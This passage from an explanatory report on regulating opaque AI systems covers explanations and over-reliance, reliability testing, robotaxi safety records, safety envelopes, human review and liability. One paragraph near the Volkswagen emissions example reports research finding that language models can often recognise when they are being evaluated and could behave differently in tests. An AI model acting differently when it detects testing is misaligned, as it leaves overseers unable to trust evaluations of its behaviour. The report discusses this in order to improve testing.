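Medical studies are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the better results. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI but no explanations to 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of them got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*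 reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### When explanations do reduce over-reliance

Some explanations can help even when the average effect is close to zero. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking.

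One study used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. A simulated AI told participants which of four exits was correct, and was wrong a fifth of the time. For some groups it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones by an estimated 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). The estimated reduction for medium mazes was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), so a smaller benefit there remains possible.

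The large mazes were tedious to solve, but following a highlighted line through them was still fairly easy. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, left, up"). When they turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

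A lender has to find something that the loan officer can check quickly. A chart that attributes 0.35 of a score to debt gives the officer nothing to check. If the explanation instead reads "Debts of 31,000, from a register entry with a different date of birth", the officer can see the mistake at once. Links to sources can also make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers, although broken or worthless links presumably would not.

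People may also need experience with a model to learn when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). Teams did better than the better partner by 0.30 standard deviations when people got both, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

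Loan officers get poor feedback in their ordinary work. They may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and they rarely learn that someone they refused would have repaid. A lender could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans and telling them the outcome after each one.

### The false-reassurance argument in health care

Two papers from 2021 argued that explanations of opaque medical models could lead doctors to trust the models without good reason. One of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam), points out that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model detected fluid or that it responded to a quirk of the scanner. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that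 the model detected what a doctor would have looked for.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to requiring explanations at all for opaque medical models. Any such explanation has to be post-hoc, and a doctor who reads it may wrongly feel that they understand the model. Both papers argue that regulators should instead insist on thorough testing of the model itself.

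*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create. The experiment with biased models supports this warning only in part. Accurate heatmaps did not protect clinicians from being misled, but clinicians who saw them did no worse than those who didn't. The apartment experiments are better evidence that extra information can do harm, although the information was the model itself rather than an explanation added afterwards. In contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that some people who had misread a radiology report and then got a wrong AI prediction moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for that prediction.

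The main reply is that explanations can still help developers and auditors find faults, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept. Unlike a clinician with a patient waiting, a developer has time to look through hundreds of heatmaps. If the heatmaps keep highlighting bone when the model diagnoses pneumonia, the developer has good reason to investigate, and fixing the fault protects later patients. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that benefits were more common when people's task concerned the AI itself than when they had to judge the image. Transparency also helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used their model's visible coefficients to design apartments that would fool it and say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

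The reply is convincing for developers and auditors, and a regulator could reasonably require firms to give them these tools. But it doesn't justify treating a heatmap on a doctor's screen as protection for the patient.

### A protocol for testing explanations

Few developers seem to test explanations on users. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations or whether the explanations affected their decisions. An assessor could ask the lender to test both with the people who use its explanations.

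1. Choose the real audience. If loan officers will use the explanation, test it on loan officers, with the usual time limit. If it goes into refusal letters, test it on people who have recently applied for loans. Ask them to find a planted mistake in the facts, or to choose the change that would get them approved.

2. Include cases where the model is wrong. The lender can use past loans that borrowers repaid but the network would have refused, loans that it would have approved but that went bad, and files with planted errors. Some of the errors should follow a pattern, like the bias against older patients. The test will need a larger share of wrong cases than officers normally see, so the lender should report results for right and wrong recommendations separately.

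3. Measure decisions, not satisfaction. Assign officers at random to see the recommendation with or without the explanation, and count how often each group accepts right and wrong recommendations. Ratings are a poor substitute. In the first apartment experiment, people said they had more confidence in the readable two-fact model than in the hidden eight-fact one, but followed it no more closely. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people performed best in the conditions that they liked and trusted least.

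4. Set the pass mark before the test. For example, the lender might require acceptance of wrong recommendations to fall from 60% to 50%, and acceptance of right ones to fall by no more than three points. Without the second condition, an explanation could pass by making officers reject everything. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to estimate the most that an explanation could improve decisions on a given task, which helps to avoid setting a mark that no explanation could reach.

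The test also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the lender needs about 385 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group. If each officer judges ten, it needs 39 officers per group, or about 73 if judgements by the same officer are somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.1). A small lender could share the test with others that use the same software. If the explanation fails the test, the lender may still have a legal duty to give it to applicants, but it shouldn't claim that the explanation helps its officers catch the network's mistakes.

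## What testing and safeguards can show without an explanation

A lender that cannot adequately explain its network's decisions can still measure how often they are wrong. Outcome testing doesn't require access to the network's weights, and it works well for common errors. Showing that an error is very rare requires far more test cases, sometimes more than anyone could collect.

### The 3/n rule

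Suppose a system fails independently on a share p of cases. The chance that it handles n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n cases without a failure is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A lender that checks 3,000 decisions and finds no serious mistakes can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 1,000.

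A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the lender would then need about 4,700 cases to make the same claim. The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 cases fails a third as often as the lender allows, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for loans. For airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of operation, to support this target. The target is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many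 critical systems.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough to make the testing practical.

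| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experimental program, repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

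Slow systems are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A loan network is more like this than like a flight computer, since the lender can rerun old applications very quickly. But the tester also has to know the right answer for each input, so the lender can only use loans with a known outcome.

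Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For that observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. To have even odds of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer would need to believe before the test that the system could run that long.

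That belief has to come from knowledge of how people designed and built the system. A short, readable program has an advantage here over an opaque network, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that even good engineering practice justifies enough confidence. Even if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should give it only an 11/12 chance of succeeding again. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability statistically.

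Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People know this because very many copies ran for years, but someone who has to approve a new system before anybody uses it doesn't have that evidence.

### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Driverless cars have a much easier target, because human drivers crash often enough to give a measurable standard. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

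Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. The evidence for these outcomes is strong because the events are common and the differences are large.

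Deaths are harder to assess. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes. With so few deaths, the result depends heavily on which ones are counted. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) said that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. A regulator who counted only crashes caused by the software would need a way to identify them.

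Independent figures also show fewer crashes, but the reduction is smaller. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. An average over several cities is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a new one. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, the results apply only to the vehicles studied.

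None of this explains why a car brakes when it does. The lack of an explanation may hardly matter to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, but it matters more when something about the car or the road changes.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future cases, and that the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an expert's mailing-list post from December 2025, defends such best-case calculations because they expose claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing changed. The expert considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

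A test can show much less when its cases are not independent. If a lender's 3,000 test files consist of 30 situations with 100 near-copies of each, finding no failures shows only that fewer than about one situation in ten causes failures.

Test results may not hold when conditions change. Testing a network on loans from good years doesn't show how it will perform in a recession. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record doesn't show how well its cars drive in snow, and driving more miles in Phoenix wouldn't show it.

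Random testing can miss errors in rare cases. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has an unusual kind of pension, and the network gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 3,000 applications has a 74% chance of containing none of these applicants. The lender's claim of "below 1 in 1,000" would still be true, but useless to them. The lender can deliberately collect such cases and report their results separately, but somebody has to think of the pension first. Reading a procedure sometimes reveals such a gap without a test case.

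An update can introduce a new fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a recall of software in use between the releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as possibly blocking the bus. Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months.

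Crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, since Waymo knew of no collisions linked to it. Waymo also pools crash data from all its software releases, because each release alone has too few miles. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect, but the current version accounts for only part of the record. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

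Tests can mislead when a system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and fully clean their exhaust only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would have given the same false result. An inspector could in principle find this behaviour in Volkswagen's code, but a machine-learning model could learn something similar without any line of code that specifies it.

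Language models can often recognise when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, scored 0.83 (chance is 0.5), and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it may not. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real cases, and can compare the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

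### Shadow running, staged release and trials

In shadow running, the new system receives every real case and records what it would have done, while the existing system or a person makes the decision. This avoids unrealistic test cases at almost no risk, but it cannot show what happens when people act on the output. Shadow running would not have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, because patients with asthma would still have received intensive care.

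In a staged release, the system makes real decisions for a small share of cases, and the share grows only if the results are acceptable. Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 applications. If the system makes a serious mistake once in 500 cases, there is an 86% chance that at least one appears in this stage. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 1%. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but does little about very rare ones. It also depends on seeing mistakes quickly. If a loan defaults after three years, the lender may learn of the mistake too late to stop the wider release.

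A randomised trial assigns cases by chance to the new system or the old one, so any large difference in results comes from the system rather than from who received it. The best-known example for medical AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most mammograms in this group were read by one radiologist, and those with the highest scores by two.

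| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. Because some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, the trial's main measure was cancers that came to light between screenings, many of which a better reading might have caught. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI passed, although the trial did not prove that it reduced these cancers. They also planned a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women so that they could stop early if necessary.

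The MASAI trial supports using that software that way in Swedish screening. Its results do not explain why the software gave a particular woman a low score, and a hospital with different scanners or less experienced readers should expect somewhat different results.

A lender could also run a trial by granting loans to a small random sample of the applicants its network would refuse. This is the most direct way to learn how many refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender would lose money on some of the loans.

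### A written-rule envelope

Engineers can put an opaque component inside a written program that limits what its choices can do, so that they don't have to show it never makes a dangerous one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version in 2001. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, with a simple, well-understood one as a backup. A short program monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

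The boundary can be calculated from the car's speed, braking and response time. A car travelling at 15 metres a second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it needs another 7.5 metres. Braking whenever something stands in the car's path within 27 metres therefore leaves at least 0.75 metres to spare, however the network chose the car's speed, as long as that speed is no more than 15 metres a second and the road surface allows the assumed braking.

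Safety envelopes have worked in practice, even when the opaque component they constrain is a human. Many US Air Force F-16s carry a system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness.

For the lender, the envelope might be a rule that the network may not refuse applicants who have missed no payments and whose debt is under 20% of their income. Such cases would go to a loan officer. An inspector can check this rule by reading it, and it holds whatever the network's weights are. But the network's decisions within the envelope are as opaque as before.

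An envelope also depends on its measurements, and the braking rule does nothing if the sensors miss the obstacle. Suppose a network makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours and the envelope misses one such choice in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous choice gets through once in 10 million hours. But if one dangerous choice in 100 happens because dirt has covered a camera that both rely on, one gets through about every 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separately written versions of a program also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second version helps much less than it would if the failures were independent.

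Some tasks have no useful envelope. For example, nobody can write a short rule for which mammograms are safe to dismiss, because such a rule would largely solve the problem the network is meant to solve.

### Automatic shut-off

A shut-off stops the system when a measurement crosses a limit. In 2012 a faulty update at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A program that halted trading when orders sent exceeded orders received by a fixed amount would have stopped most of this, even if nobody understood the bug.

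Shut-offs work best where stopping is safe. A lender can suspend its network and let officers decide, though this causes delay. A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight can't just stop, so it needs a fallback that can keep control.

Designers also have to choose how easily the shut-off triggers, and false alarms tempt them to weaken it. The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because earlier versions had braked for things that weren't there. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own system. The main remaining protection was the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

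### Human review

People are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that supervising partly automated cars causes attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Experts concentrating on a task have the same problem. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

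A reviewer who doesn't defer to the system can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the school-bus recall. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, who had to confirm whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but it would have been better for the car to stay stopped than to act on the assistant's answer.

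Designers sometimes count on people to respond in ways they cannot. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within about four seconds. The automatic system that caused the movement followed written rules and relied on one sensor at a time. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Human review is more useful when the reviewer has time, information the machine lacks and the authority to overrule it. The lender can measure how well review works by planting errors in officers' ordinary work, just as it can plant errors to test explanations. If officers catch 40% of the planted errors, review cuts such errors from, say, 10 per 1,000 decisions to 6. That reduction is useful, but a regulator should not treat review as a guarantee.

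### Monitoring and event recording

Monitoring can detect changes after release, such as a rise in complaints or a shift in the kind of applications arriving, but it is slow to detect changes in rare events. If serious errors normally occur once in 1,000 decisions and an update doubles the rate, the lender needs about 9,000 decisions to have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 1,000 decisions a month, that takes nine months, and the extra errors continue in the meantime. Shifts in the inputs show up much faster, but they don't always mean more errors.

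An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. On the day of its losses, Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

Outsiders can monitor a system only if the operator reports enough data. US rules require companies to report driverless-car crashes but not the miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which of 736 crashes a human driver would have reported, and decided that only 22% qualified. *Rise of the machines* calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

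Event recording helps only after an incident. In Austin, the NTSB could see from the records what query the car sent, how the assistant answered and the order of events. Some of the evidence came from outside the company, from the school bus's own cameras and the school district's reports of the incidents. Records held by someone other than the operator are especially valuable because the operator can't decide which ones to keep.

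### Learned components in aircraft

Developers of conventional flight software trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, then check that their tests exercise all of the code. They do not try to prove by testing that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The most critical software gets the strictest checks. Requirements cannot be traced this way in a neural network, because no individual weight implements a requirement.

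In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and freeze the weights before use. They also have to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after an incident. The agency accepts that developers may not always be able to explain the system's inner workings in enough detail, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup.

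Darren Cofer and colleagues built a demonstration of this kind in 2020 for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline. Several independent monitors checked whether the network's output was trustworthy and whether the aircraft was staying within safe limits. If either check failed, a small component generated from a formal specification took control from the network and brought the aircraft to a safe state. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective.

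This division makes the testing feasible. If a failure of the network only makes the aircraft stop on the runway, a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours may be tolerable, and 3,000 hours of testing without a failure can support that rate. The monitors and the switch have to meet the much stricter requirement, but they are small enough for engineers to analyse. A backup used in the air would also have to fly the aircraft, so it could not be nearly as simple.

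Engineers can sometimes prove how a network will behave across a whole range of inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined experimental networks, each with 300 units, that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Their program, Reluplex, checked every possible input within a given range rather than a sample. It proved, for example, that certain networks would never advise a turn in the wrong direction when another aircraft approached from a particular side. It also found an input for which one network broke a rule the researchers had expected it to follow.

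A proof like this can establish what no amount of testing could, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the network gives the advice it does. But someone has to state the property precisely, which is easy for the angle of an approaching aircraft and very hard for "a pedestrian in a photograph". The calculation also becomes much harder as networks grow. Littlewood and Strigini warned long before these networks existed that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

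## How regulators can respond when neither route is available

Testing can show how often an opaque system fails, and safeguards can limit the damage. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify letting the system make decisions nobody can explain. The main proposals are to forbid such systems, to allow those that work well enough, to allow those whose decisions people can challenge, and to make the owner pay when something goes wrong. Regulators can and usually should combine these proposals.

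### Prohibition

One of the strictest rules comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE). Under its binding *Model Management Standards*, a methodology that a bank acquires from a third party and does not fully understand "must not be considered fit for purpose". A bank whose staff lack the skills to manage a complex model should simplify or replace it. The standards cover every licensed bank and explicitly include artificial intelligence models.

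How much this rule forbids depends on what "methodology" means. A bank can fully understand the method used to train a neural network without understanding the network itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take the rule to cover any third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand, and on that reading a bank could hardly buy a neural network. Japan's supervisor is more lenient and accepts that banks may have to validate third-party models on the best information available. A strict ban would disrupt a lot of existing practice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

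The UAE's central bank has since issued guidance specifically on AI. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that customers should be able to ask for human review or an explanation of an AI decision, and should have an alternative if they don't want AI to decide. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these principles are non-binding. According to Plenitude Consulting's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026), the central bank expects firms to govern AI in line with the older standards. The strict rule therefore still stands, but the new guidance seems to accept human review where no explanation is available.

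The main drawback of a ban is losing whatever the opaque system does better. At the rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, banning the software could mean about 140 fewer cancers found at screening for every 100,000 women, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, adds that if better models are harder to explain, a minimum standard of transparency would prevent improvement. Such a standard would also have regulators making design choices, such as how deep a network may be, and the cost of compliance would favour large firms.

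These arguments are good for scans and speech, where no readable model performs nearly as well as an opaque one. They are weak when a scorecard works about as well, because a regulator can then ban the opaque model with little loss, as Rudin's mandate would.

### Proven performance

Doctors have long accepted treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Supporters of opaque medical AI conclude that careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation. They argue that a regulator who insists on explanations will sometimes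 choose the less accurate system, and that patients will die as a result.

The comparison with drug approval is a good argument for testing, but it sets a high standard. A new drug normally has to go through trials in patients, and the molecule then stays the same. Developers may test a model only on old records and then update it a month later. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, so a regulator who applied the same standard to models would expect to reject many promising ones. The comparison also fits medicine better than lending, because a patient and a doctor usually want the same result, while a refused borrower may get no benefit from the accuracy that protects the lender.

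Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a more careful version. They argue that people can justifiably believe an opaque medical algorithm's results if there are good indicators that it is reliable, but that acting on those results also requires moral reasons. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but point out that the two kinds of justification are not always easy to separate in medicine. For example, when a program reports only "high risk" or "low risk", whoever set its cut-off has already decided how many missed cases are worth accepting to avoid a false alarm, even though the result looks like a statement of fact.

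Several authors have suggested that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. An accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But hospitals can measure how often doctors ignore such a system, and this may change as doctors get used to it.

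Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, describe a legal difficulty with judging software by its accuracy. When a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, a court asks what information the doctor considered and how they reasoned, because a careful doctor can be wrong without being at fault. If software that is right 95% of the time makes the same mistake, its accuracy rate doesn't show whether it should have avoided this one. Reed and colleagues also note that a driverless car could have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. A regulator can deal with that by choosing the performance measures before the test. The problem of fault is harder, because good performance can justify putting a system into use but doesn't show whether anyone did anything wrong when a patient is injured.

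Blackman reviews both sides of the medical debate and opposes opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This seems about right, provided the people supervising the system can catch its mistakes in practice.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

In a 2018 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that regulators may hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. The law accepts a judge's reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, without an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the law should require the same kind of reasons from an algorithm, rather than a description of its internal workings. Walmsley cites them in support of the view that full transparency may be too much to ask.

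There is good evidence that people's stated reasons can be wrong. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some of those reasons fitted only the rejected face. Language models that will justify either outcome of a hiring case do something similar.

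Other philosophers, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have defended a double standard in some situations. One reason to hold machines to a higher standard is that people are easier to investigate. Bathaee points out that lawyers can cross-examine a person, who will also have left emails and memos. But a model may be more transparent than a person in one respect, because an investigator can rerun it on the same case with only the applicant's sex changed. Nobody can run that test on a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

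A better reason is that machine-learning systems make unfamiliar errors. Reed and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the software apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. A human driver might have hit the same vehicle, but not for that reason. People know roughly when other drivers are likely to fail, such as late at night or after drinking, but that knowledge does little to help them predict when the software will fail.

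The number of lenders using the same model also matters. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same model, all three will refuse one in 20. Human loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but they vary more than those of a single shared model.

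Zerilli and colleagues therefore have a strong case against requiring an explanation of a model's internal workings where a person doing the same job would only have to give reasons. Regulators should still require reasons for the model's decisions, because a loan officer has to give them. It is also reasonable to require far more testing of a model that decides 100,000 cases than of an officer who decides 500.

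### Decisions that people can contest

Walmsley argues that people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how it was made. If the lender refused our applicant because of the wrong income figure, a payslip is enough to show the mistake. Contestability could take three forms. A person could review the output and have the power to change it. Developers could ask users during design what they consider accurate and fair. Or the system could learn from each successful challenge, as a music service learns from songs that people skip.

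Learning from challenges is the most original of these and the least convincing for decisions about people. People wrongly refused a loan may complain, but those wrongly granted one won't, so a system that learned only from complaints would drift towards approving everyone. Walmsley accepts that music is a poor guide to parole, where the state and the prisoner want different things, and suggests using other signals, such as how often parole boards override the score. But if a board always followed the score, there would be no overrides to learn from, even if the score were often wrong.

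Most mistakes will also go unchallenged. Suppose a network wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal and half of those succeed. The appeals correct 25 mistakes and leave 975. The people who never appeal may be those with the least time, money or confidence. The lender could find more of the mistakes by reviewing a random sample of refusals itself.

The most serious problem is that people cannot argue an appeal without knowing what to argue against. The Dutch parents could not say what was wrong with a risk score they knew nothing about. Under Robodebt, the average was simple enough to challenge, but in practice people had to disprove a debt that the government had never proved. Walmsley notes that in some cases US courts did not let defendants cross-examine the COMPAS score as they could a human witness. A right to contest is much more useful if the operator has to justify the decision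 once someone disputes it, but it helps little when the harm comes before anyone can appeal, as with a missed tumour.

### Making the operator answer for errors

Bathaee wants liability to depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it, because many legal claims require proof of what someone intended or could foresee. If nobody can tell why the system acted, the claimant may be unable to prove either.

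| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Close human supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Court asks whether relying on the system was justified |
| Little human supervision | Owner is liable for carelessness in testing, limiting or monitoring it | Owner bears the risk of what the system does |

Suppose a bank uses opaque software to value homes, and an investor loses money because a valuation was wrong. Under Bathaee's proposal, if bank staff made the final decisions, the court would ask whether they ignored odd results or skipped reasonable tests. If the software worked on its own, the court would ask whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. Where the law requires the bank to justify what it did, using an opaque system would also count as initial evidence that the bank had no sufficient justification beyond the software's past accuracy, and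 the bank would have to prove otherwise. A valuer's independent report might be enough, so the rule gives the bank a reason to get one.

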